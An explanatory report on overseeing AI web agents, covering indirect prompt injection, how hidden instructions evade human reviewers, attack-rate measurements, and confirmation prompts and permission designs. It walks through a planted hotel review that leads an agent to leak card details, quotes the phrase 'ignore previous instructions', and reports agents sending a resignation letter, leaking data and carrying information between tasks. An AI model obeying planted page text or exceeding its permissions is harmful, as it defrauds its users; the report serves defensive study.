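# Reviewing what AI agents do across many websites: approval prompts, automated classifiers and audits

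## How web agents work and where review can happen

A web agent is an AI system that opens web pages and acts on them to finish a task for its user. It clicks, types, fills in forms, buys things and sends messages. The pages it reads come from strangers, and many carry comments, reviews and advertisements that the site's owner did not write. Some of this material may contain hidden instructions, which are text or imagery that someone plants in a page to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

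An agent can read dozens or hundreds of pages in one task, far more than its user will look at, so whoever is responsible for the agent has to choose where to use limited human attention. The agent can pause and ask the user before it does anything that matters. A separate AI model can review the pages and actions, and involve a person only when something looks wrong. Or a person can audit some of the finished work. How well each method works depends on how the agent operates and what a reviewer can still do at that point.

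### The agent's loop

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, a study of attacks on browser agents, divide such an agent into a user interface, a service that runs the AI model, and a browsing environment. The model itself never touches a website. It takes in text and images and puts out text, and the software around it turns that output into clicks and keystrokes. The work goes round in a loop:

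1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. The software opens a page and passes its contents to the model, as text, as a screenshot or as both.
3. The model chooses an action, such as following a link or typing into a field.
4. The software carries out the action and passes the result, often a new page, back to the model.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model judges the task finished.

A session is one run of this loop on one task, together with the record of every page the agent read and every action it took. Most actions in a session only gather information. A few are consequential actions, which have effects outside the session, such as making a purchase, sending a message, deleting something or disclosing data. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. For example, following a link looks like reading, but the link's address can carry the user's data to the site's owner.

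The agent often works with the user's own access. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser, works with the same context and data that the user has. If the user is logged in to an email account or a bank, the agent may be able to act there too.

### Why text on a page can act as an order

At every turn, the model receives a single input containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the session history and the newest page. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this input as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", tokens being the short pieces of text the model processes. Well-written conventional software separates commands from data, so a hotel's description cannot cancel a booking. A language model has no such separation and bases its next action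 on the whole input, so a sentence on a page that reads like an order can affect the result in the same way as a sentence from the user.

Developers put delimiters around the different parts of the input, but the delimiters are tokens too. A passage that Willison (2025) posted on his weblog describes a way around each of the obvious fixes. Attackers can write their own delimiters, and if the model ranks instructions by source, they can claim a higher rank. OpenAI trains its models towards such a ranking, in research that its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls Instruction Hierarchy. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions from a web page, but it can't guarantee that the model won't, because the ranking is learned and an attacker can look for wording that breaks it.

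The user may have no way of noticing these instructions. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, each inserted in a different way. Software that extracts text from a page generally ignores the styling, so it keeps words that a browser does not display. Extraction removed two of the instructions, one in a code comment and one in an image's description. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, but a person could have read only one of them. The other three were in white type on a white background, in a block that the browser does not show, and in an element one pixel wide. Saxton tested a single home-made page, but the same mechanism applies to other pages.

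An agent that works from screenshots would miss white text on a white background, but it has other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pop-ups misdirected agents, and one in which small changes to a page's pixels, captured in an agent's screenshot, steered the agent.

An attacker doesn't need to hide anything, either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. One email from 2025 read like routine office correspondence about a restructuring and asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made a request that fitted the email's subject.

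### A hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a double room in Lisbon for two nights at under €150 a night. The browser has stored the user's name, phone number and payment card. The agent searches, opens a comparison site and reads the pages of five hotels. Among the guest reviews on the fourth page, someone has planted instructions for AI assistants to enter the user's contact and card details in a form on another website before making any reservation.

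That paragraph is now part of the model's input, along with the room prices and the user's request. The model may ignore it, but if it treats the paragraph as a step in the booking, its next actions are to open the other website, fill in the form and submit it. The agent then goes back, picks the best hotel and books it. The user gets a real reservation at a good price and has no reason to suspect anything.

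OpenAI demonstrated a cruder version of the same sequence. Its automated attacker, trained to find weaknesses, placed a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Someone would notice that failure within hours, whereas the hotel guest might not discover the theft until they read a card statement.

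### What the makers say

Companies that build these agents say prompt injection remains unsolved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and added that no browser agent is immune.

Progress since then has been large. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results on attacks that the security company Gray Swan gathered from public contests. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For tasks in which the model operates a graphical screen, the figure for fifteen attempts was 4.1%. Most of the other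 companies' models in the comparison fell between 24% and 53%. Claude's results are good, and Anthropic obtained them without its specific safeguards against prompt injection. But repeating an attack costs almost nothing. The *System Card* notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, and a 0.1% success rate would still mean about one success.

The Decoder, a technology news site, argues that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams is misleading, because phishing exploits human inattention and trust while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. This seems right about the cause, but the comparison is more useful as a guide to defence. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker now and then, so it caps the refunds. A limit or check outside the model helps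 however the deception works.

The attacks have also appeared outside the laboratory. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use the technique in significant numbers. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

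### Four points of review

It is possible to intervene at four points in the hotel booking. The first is before the agent reads the page. A page classifier, a model that judges whether a page contains a hidden instruction, could flag the planted review and have the software remove it or warn the agent. Anthropic uses this kind of classifier to scan all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's input.

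The next point for review is the proposed action, when the model has chosen to submit the form but the software has not yet done it. The user can approve or refuse the action through a confirmation prompt, or an action reviewer, a model separate from the agent, can judge whether the action fits the request. OpenAI's Safe Url is a mechanism of this type. It checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the data and asks for consent, or blocks the transmission.

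A reviewer can also follow the live session. On sensitive sites, OpenAI's agent has used a "Watch Mode", which requires the user to keep the tab open and pauses the agent if the user moves away. Watching the whole run has an advantage over judging single actions because each step of a harmful plan can look ordinary. For example, opening an unfamiliar website and typing a phone number into a form are both normal when booking a hotel. OpenAI's automated attacker found ways to lead an agent through harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps.

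Finally, review can happen after the session ends, using its record. An auditor who reads the record would find the form, and a sampling audit does this for a chosen fraction of finished sessions. By then the card details have already been sent, but the user can still cancel the card, and the operator can look for other sessions that visited the same page.

At some of these points the reviewer checks content, looking for attempts to manipulate the agent, and at others the reviewer checks actions, looking for anything the agent is about to do that the user would not want, whatever the reason. OpenAI uses two terms from security engineering to describe what an attack needs. The source is a way to influence the system, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the hotel case, the review is the source and the form is the sink.

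Content checks and action checks can each catch things the other misses. OpenAI thinks well-developed attacks usually get past content filters, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context. An action reviewer can stop an attack without recognising the lie if it notices that the agent is about to send card details to a site unrelated to the reservation. It can also stop mistakes that no attacker caused. But if the planted review had only praised one hotel and told the agent to choose it, the agent would have proposed a booking in the right city, on the right dates and within the budget. An action reviewer would have had little reason to object, so only a content check would have had much chance of catching the attack.

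Anthropic combines both kinds in what it calls auto mode, reasoning that an attack must then defeat two separate layers. In July 2026 it published tests of auto mode in 129 browser scenarios, each attacked ten times using attacks from professional testers. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode on. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%. Anthropic switched both layers on at once, so the tests cannot show how much each contributed. It also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

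Whatever the reviewer looks at, a check can happen before or after an action takes effect. Checking first can prevent the effect but makes the agent wait. A later check doesn't delay the user, but it can only limit or repair the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the monitoring of the company's internal AI use, listing "asynchronous monitoring" and "blocking interventions" under separate headings. Watching a live session can be either kind of check, depending on whether the watcher stops the agent before or after it submits a form.

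### Four rates for judging a reviewer

Any reviewer, human or automated, sometimes lets bad items through and sometimes flags harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a page classifier reads 10,000 pages, 10 of which contain a hidden instruction.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pages with a hidden instruction | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless pages | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

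The base rate is the share of reviewed items that are bad, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

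Catch rate and false-alarm rate describe how the reviewer handles bad and harmless pages respectively. Precision also depends on the base rate. If 100 of the 10,000 pages were bad and the classifier's catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would flag 90 bad pages and about 99 harmless ones, and precision would rise to about 48%. Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging a page. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues complain that many of the systems they examined do not expose such a score, so operators cannot tune them to a target.

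The attack success rates that the makers publish measure how often an attack succeeds once the agent has encountered it, so they can't be used to estimate how often users run into attacks. The base rate also depends on whether one counts pages or sessions. If the hotel agent reads forty pages and one of them is malicious, the base rate is 2.5% by page, but the session as a whole has still leaked the user's card.

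## Why a person cannot inspect every page

Suppose an agent reads 50 web pages of 1,000 words each to finish a task. A person who reads 238 words a minute would need three and a half hours to read them. A service that runs a million such tasks a day would need about 437,500 people, each reading for eight hours a day, to inspect every page.

Agents in recent tests opened fewer pages than that. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 long web-search tasks. Each model averaged between 7.7 and 18.4 different pages per task. At 1,000 words a page, a reader would need 32 to 77 minutes for each task. Reading the pages from a million such tasks a day would still take about 67,000 to 161,000 full-time readers.

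Counting opened pages also leaves out search results. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) reports tests in which agents opened only seven or eight pages per task but ran 60 to 68 searches. The tasks came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require long searches. Each search returned a list of extracts from web pages, and an extract can contain a planted sentence too.

The figure of 1,000 words a page has some support from a study of ChatGPT Deep Research logs, published in June 2026 by Peec AI, a company that sells analytics on AI search. When the tool first opened a page, it typically received about 5,700 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, though the page itself could be much longer. On pages with 60 or more links, about two thirds of what the tool received was menus and markup, which a human reviewer would also have to get through.

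A person can't read fast enough to keep up with an agent. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can tell browsing agents from people, had agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on test sites. They typically finished within three minutes, and a person reads about 700 words in that time. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses 3.97 million search sessions, in which more than half of the gaps between consecutive searches lasted ten seconds or less. If the agent had to wait for someone to read each page, the user might as well do the task without it.

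The amount of reading is also growing quickly. Page requests triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, according to company figures cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026).

### How exposure grows with the number of pages

Let *h* be the probability that a page contains a hidden instruction, and *n* the number of pages the agent reads. Each page is clean with probability 1 − *h*, so all *n* pages are clean with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The probability of meeting at least one hostile page is therefore

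P = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

The table gives this probability for two values of *h*. The first is only an illustration, and the second comes from a measurement described below.

| Pages read | *h* = 1 in 1,000 | *h* = 1 in 124,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.008% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.16% |

When the probability is small, it is close to *n* times *h*, so an agent that reads twice as many pages runs about twice the risk. Across a million tasks of 50 pages each, agents would encounter a hidden instruction in about 48,800 tasks at the higher rate and about 400 at the lower one. Most of these encounters would probably do no harm, because the agent would also have to follow the instruction. But a reviewer who wants to find them has to read most of the pages. If one page in a session is hostile and the reviewer reads a random tenth of the pages, the chance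 of finding it is one in ten.

The formula assumes that every page is equally likely to be hostile and that pages are independent, so finding one hostile page doesn't make another more likely. Neither is true of the real web, where some kinds of site are riskier than others and hostile pages cluster on particular sites. In an extreme case, the agent reads 50 pages of a single site whose pages are either all hostile or all clean. With *h* at 1 in 1,000, the chance of meeting a hidden instruction is then 0.1% instead of 4.9%. Real sessions fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested visited 4.7 to 9.2 different domains per task on average, fewer than the number of pages they opened.

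### How common hidden instructions are

The lower rate in the table comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". These phrases also occur in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers sorted the 27,860 matches into groups and reviewed them, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

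This count is a lower bound on hidden instructions of all kinds, because the search could only find wordings that the researchers had thought of. It also missed instructions in images, most instructions in other languages and most pages behind a login. The count is probably too high as a measure of attacks on users, because many of the instructions target programs that copy websites in bulk. These instructions tell an AI reader to return random numbers, forbid it to reuse personal information, or are meant to make it reveal that it is a machine. The full collection had 15,387 instructions, including some from two search engines for internet-connected servers, and only 13 were attempts to extract data.

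Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google reached a similar conclusion about the public web in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). They also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to sort the results. They found pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, including one page that lured agents to an endless stream of text. Only a small number of the instructions were meant to steal data, and those were crude. The researchers gave no overall rate, but malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

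Khodayari and colleagues found the 9,676 pages on just 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in their sample (a host is roughly one website). Rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and highest on those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job listing and shopping sites had raised rates even among some of the more popular sites, while banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates. The risk therefore depends heavily on the task, and an agent that compares offers from little-known shops is more exposed than one that checks a bank balance.

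Common Crawl also contains little of what an agent reads when it is logged in as the user, such as emails, shared documents and social media feeds, and an attacker can choose to put instructions there. One in 124,000 is a reasonable starting estimate for random pages on the public web, but it is not a reliable rate for any particular agent.

### What the agent reads and what a person sees

A person who opens the same address as an agent may not see what the agent read, so even hiring enough people to check every page would not solve the problem. The person sees only the visual layout that a browser produces from the page's code. The agent's software may give the model the code itself (HTML), a simplified text version, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is an outline of headings, buttons and labels that browsers build for screen readers.

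On Saxton's page about bin collections, text could reach a model without appearing on the screen, and this is the normal case in web scans. About 87% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to people. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as code comments and the technical headers that a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text would miss many of them. Even among the 4,608 instructions inside ordinary page elements, the researchers could see only about 5% when they loaded the pages in a browser. About 59% were present but hidden, most often because the text matched the background, lay under another element or sat outside the visible area.

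A page's format also affects how the model responds. The same researchers gave 13 models pages containing 100 different instructions and asked for a summary of each. The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when given plain text, but only 1.1% when given HTML. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden, so the sentence looks like an ordinary part of the page to the model, while a person checking the page in a browser doesn't see it at all.

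A website can also send different content to different visitors, which is called cloaking. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites twice, changing only the name on the request, once to an ordinary browser's and once to that of OpenAI's page fetcher. The supposed agent received the same page on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Text written only for agents was rare, so cloaked attacks do not seem to be common on popular sites. Cloaking is easy to use, though, and harder for people to notice when it targets agents than when it targets search engines. People who clicked on a cloaked search result could see that something was wrong, but an agent's user may never open the page.

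Pages also change when no one is trying to deceive visitors. When the same researchers compared ordinary visits without allowing for natural variation, 7.2% of sites appeared to treat visitors differently, only because advertisements, timestamps and other content had changed. A reviewer who opens the page later faces larger changes. Khodayari and colleagues looked for instructions inside page elements and found them missing in about a third of cases, although some sites may have been hiding them from the automated browser.

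The agent may have read an old copy of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen and colleagues put unique codes on test pages and asked AI search services about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered from copies stored for another user, and after a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. None of the services read content that appears only after a page runs JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load text. A reviewer who opens the same page in an ordinary browser could therefore see different content from what the agent read.

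Saving the exact input that the model received and showing it to the reviewer would deal with hidden text, cloaking and old copies, and any serious review needs such a record. But it makes the reading even slower, because a page's HTML is much longer than its visible text. In the summary test, a fifth of the runs on HTML failed, mainly because the pages were too long for some of the models. A person would have to search the same code for one suspicious sentence.

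The reader must also recognise the malicious sentence as an attack. For the original BrowseSafe benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used language models to rewrite visible paragraphs so that the attack matched the subject of the page. One example in their instructions for detectors is a remark that customer service updates now go to an email address whose domain resembles the company's real one. Someone who knew the real domain might notice the difference, but a person reading their fortieth page of the day could easily miss it.

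### How researchers collected real cases

Researchers who want to study attacks face the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues extended their benchmark in *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), using pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They took about 603,000 pages that an automated classifier had flagged and added up to 3,000 a day that matched suspicious patterns. After they removed duplicates, 1,092,957 candidates remained. At 1,000 words a page, one person would need about 76,500 hours to read them, or around forty years of full-time work.

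The researchers instead asked three AI models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) twice each whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and kept the page if at least four of the six votes were yes. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the candidates. An automated system had already flagged the candidates as suspicious, so this percentage doesn't measure how common attacks are on the web. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many pages the agent had read in total and how many attacks the first filters had missed.

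Other models then rewrote the pages to remove private information while leaving the planted instructions unchanged. People checked a random sample of about a tenth of the rewritten pages. Each attacked page is paired with a clean copy that is identical except that the instruction is missing. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 use instructions from real websites and the rest come from the first BrowseSafe.

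In 24.4% of the pairs, the instruction and the page shared no language, usually because the instruction was in English and the page was not. An English sentence on a Russian page may look odd to someone who knows both languages, but a user who reads only Russian may not understand it. The pages and instructions are in dozens of languages, so a review team would need people who can read many languages, or translations that someone would have to check.

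About three quarters of the benchmark's instructions are in ordinary paragraphs, user comments or the text of shared documents, and fewer than 2% are in the category for hidden text. This doesn't contradict the finding that most hidden instructions are invisible, because the researchers required every instruction to appear in all four versions of the page, including the screenshot. They moved any instruction that failed this check and tried again, discarding the pair after three failed attempts. This makes it possible to compare detectors fairly across formats, but the placements can't show where attackers usually put their text. Khodayari and colleagues had the opposite bias, since they searched technical headers that many agents never pass to the model. It is still unknown how many of the hidden instructions that agents encounter in practice are visible to people.

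### Where close reading can still work

Many tasks are short enough for a person to check. Nearly half of the sessions in *Agentic Search in the Wild* consisted of a single search. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), a study of agents in commercial use, the median task started by a user took only two requests to the AI model. About two thirds of the 6,172 tasks that *WebAnything* (2026) generated for training web agents took ten steps or fewer. These studies count searches, requests and steps rather than pages, but a large share of the tasks must have involved only a few pages.

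Close reading makes most sense when the task is short, the sites are familiar and a mistake would be serious. Suppose an agent pays an electricity bill on the supplier's website and reads three pages of 1,000 words each. A person could read them in less than 13 minutes, and a customer who has paid there before would need to check only the amount, the account and anything unusual. Hidden text is less of a concern because strangers can't normally post on those pages, so an attacker would have to break into the site or corrupt something it loads. If the operator also prevents the agent from leaving the site, the person knows in advance what there is to read.

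The hotel search from the previous section is different, though such errands are common. The comparison site may be well known, but strangers write its reviews, and the agent may follow links to hotels the user has never heard of. Familiar email and document-sharing services have the same weakness, because the user trusts the service but not everyone who can send a message or edit a file.

Short tasks also account for only part of the work. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, the median session took two requests, but the longest 5% took at least 76 and the longest 1% at least 250. An agent can save its user the most time in these long sessions, but reading everything the agent read would also take the longest.

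## The case for asking the user before consequential actions

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 web pages to find the best washing machine under €600 and then orders it. A person would need about 70 hours to read those pages, but less than a minute to check the order's model, price and delivery address. However many pages the agent reads, most tasks involve only a few consequential actions, so a person can realistically check them all.

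An instruction hidden in a web page can lead to the theft of money or data only if the agent acts on it. If the user refuses that action, the theft doesn't happen, even if nobody finds the page that caused it. The user can also refuse ordinary mistakes, such as a booking for the wrong month.

The user also has plans and preferences that the developer can't know. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that stops agents from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. The rule would obstruct a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and it would be too lax for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. An agent that asks before sending the details can serve both users.

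Asking the user works only if the agent pauses at the right moments and the prompt accurately shows what is about to happen. The user must also notice anything wrong, which is less likely when prompts are frequent.

### How a confirmation prompt works

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is an early statement of the design. Operator was a web agent that OpenAI released to a limited group of users in January 2025. Its confirmation prompts worked roughly like this:

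1. OpenAI sorted actions in advance by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them.
2. Operator carried out low-risk steps, such as searching for shoes and going to the checkout, without asking.
3. It paused just before the step that would take effect, such as completing the purchase.
4. It told the user what it was about to do and asked whether to go ahead.
5. If the user agreed, it completed the action. Otherwise the user could correct it or stop the task.

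OpenAI considered some tasks, such as bank transactions, too risky even with an approval prompt, so it trained Operator to refuse them. On a synthetic test, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused.

The agent asks just before the consequential action so that the user can see what they are approving. If it asks for permission to book a hotel at the start of the task, the user has to approve the booking without knowing the price. Just before the booking, the prompt can show the hotel, the dates and the total. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Operator to delete every email under a Gmail label. Operator selected the emails and asked before deleting them, so the user could check the selection.

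A prompt can still mislead the user if the model writes it. In another example, Operator checked an inbox that contained a planted email. It reported "an email from you with a link to a survey", said that the user had requested the survey, and asked whether to proceed. The prompt repeated the attacker's story as if it were true, although OpenAI presents this as a successful defence and a user who had sent no such email would probably refuse. In a safer design, the software would take the recipient, web address, amount and data directly from the pending action and show them alongside the model's summary.

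### Which actions require approval

OpenAI has since replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent and then retired that too. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now sends users to ChatGPT Work, where the agent has a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this agent asks for confirmation before actions, such as confirming a booking or making a payment, that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment.

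Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives a longer list of actions that call for confirmation, including sending communications, changing the user's data, submitting web forms, scheduling events and opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. The form in the hotel attack would therefore need approval even if the agent did not recognise the theft. But people also submit forms to search for flights or filter a list of flats, so a broad rule can produce many routine prompts.

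The companies treat purchases differently. OpenAI's agent asks for approval and can then pay. Google's agent may ask the user to take over the browser to complete a payment, accept a site's terms or create an account. Taking over is slower than clicking "yes", but the user has to look at the actual payment page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions among the actions the company prohibits regardless of what the user has approved.

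Someone or something also has to decide, during the session, whether an action needs the user's approval. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. Chrome checks web addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and asks the user before the agent opens one. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Chrome also relies on models to recognise when to ask, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

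A hidden instruction can't change a fixed list, but it might lead a model to classify an action as needing no approval. A list covers only the cases someone thought of, while a model can recognise a payment page it has never seen, so it makes sense to use both. Either could still miss a leak through a link's address, and prompting the user for every link would bring back most of the work that confirmations are supposed to save.

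### Approving an action, a site or a plan

A user can approve single actions or something broader. Suppose the hotel booking takes 60 clicks, page loads and form entries on three websites, and the planted review sends the agent to a fourth. The number of prompts depends on what the user has to approve:

| The user approves | Prompts in a normal booking | Extra prompts during the attack |
|---|---:|---|
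| Every action | 60 | One for each step on the fourth site |
| Each new site | 3 | One, before the agent opens the fourth site |
| A plan that lists the sites | 1 | One, when the agent departs from the plan |
| Consequential actions only | 1 | One, before the agent submits the form |

Requiring approval for every action gives the user the most chances to stop the theft, but the user may stop paying attention after seeing many of the 60 routine prompts. The other arrangements need far fewer prompts and still interrupt this attack, as long as the software enforces them.

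Anthropic's browser extension has offered several of these arrangements. In its older side panel, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach, and the user can approve the plan or ask for changes. Claude then works independently within the plan, but asks before it visits other sites, downloads a file or enters sensitive information. The newer panel has no plan, and a user who chooses manual approval can allow one action, allow everything on that website, or refuse. The default is automatic approval, in which Claude reviews its own actions for safety. This default is part of a wider move away from constant prompts in 2026.

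Google also shows the user a plan before the task starts. The user can easily check the plan against the request, but approves it before the agent has read anything, so the plan can't show which hotel the agent will choose. It also offers little protection against an attack that stays on an approved site. For example, an agent with permission to use the user's email account can forward a private message without visiting any site outside the plan. A prompt before the final action is therefore still useful after the user has approved a plan.

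### Standing rules

A standing rule saves the user from answering the same question again. The usual choices are to allow something, to ask each time, or never to allow it. OpenAI's cloud browser asks by default before the agent opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Users can also allow or block particular sites. OpenAI offers similar choices in Codex, its coding agent, and labels the setting that removes all website prompts "Elevated Risk".

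An agent can have permission to use a site and still need the user's confirmation before taking consequential actions there. The cloud browser requires this confirmation on approved sites. Claude in Chrome likewise asks before it downloads files, enters potentially sensitive information or grants authorisations, even on a site the user has told it to always allow. Separating permission for the site from permission for the action matters most for email and shared documents, where strangers can add text.

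A rule can also outlast the reason for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of "dots", agents that run continuously across many tasks. In one test, each dot was given an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer the changes from business records, earlier decisions and other clues.

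OpenAI found no severe violations, but it found moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. In a separate test, dots handled all 17 cases correctly when someone explicitly changed a permission partway through. The agent seems to have more trouble inferring that a permission has changed than following an explicit change, which is a reason to let permissions expire and have the agent ask again.

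### Watch mode

Watch mode requires the user to stay present continuously rather than answer a prompt. Operator used it on sites such as email services, pausing when the user left the page or became inactive. Once ChatGPT agent had entered a sensitive site, the requirement applied for the rest of the session. OpenAI compares watching an agent on a banking site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

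A user who watches the agent can notice when a series of ordinary-looking steps is harmful. But the software can only detect whether the tab is active and the user is doing something, not whether they are following the agent's work. Watching also takes about as long as the task itself, so it is practical for paying a bill but much less so for an hour-long search.

OpenAI designed its cloud browser to continue a task after the user closes the computer, pausing when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Google expects more supervision. Chrome shows a log of the agent's steps as it works, and Google tells users that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk". It also holds them responsible for the agent's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. This is a lot to expect of users who delegated the task so they could do something else.

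### How often agents ask

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users. With no attacker involved, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

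OpenAI then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

The 92% measures how often the agent asks, so the reduction in mistakes also depends on how well the user answers. A user who catches every mistake they are shown would stop 92% of all mistakes, leaving about 0.4 of the five more serious errors per 100 tasks. A user who catches half would stop only 46%, leaving about 2.7. To reach a 90% reduction, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the 90%, so it is best read as an estimate of what confirmations can do for a very attentive user.

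Later agents had similar overall rates. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it reported that the agent asked for confirmation 94% of the time on the same test, including before every financial transaction (OpenAI, 2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives 91.0% for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Rates were higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for payments and changes to permissions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The missed prompts were therefore mostly for less serious actions, where a miss does less harm.

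All these figures are catch rates, so they don't show how often the agents interrupted users unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Judging a confirmation policy would also require its false-alarm rate, or at least the number of prompts in a typical session.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 come closer to measuring the effect on harm. The company placed models in realistic workplace software and made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It then compared the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and get approval. The table gives the share of cases with a harmful or unauthorised outcome:

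| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for each of the three older models. Its effect was largest on unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was already much more careful, so the policy had a smaller effect. Its unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious final step, while private data can leak through a message or form that does not look risky.

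Mistakes are also easier to plan for than attacks. The Operator card describes confirmations and similar measures as "speed bumps for potential attackers". The results for dots are more encouraging. OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious emails, written by an automated attacker that knew the confirmation policy, and none succeeded. In the records OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive data and sought confirmation. OpenAI then changed the policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask.

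### What users can actually control

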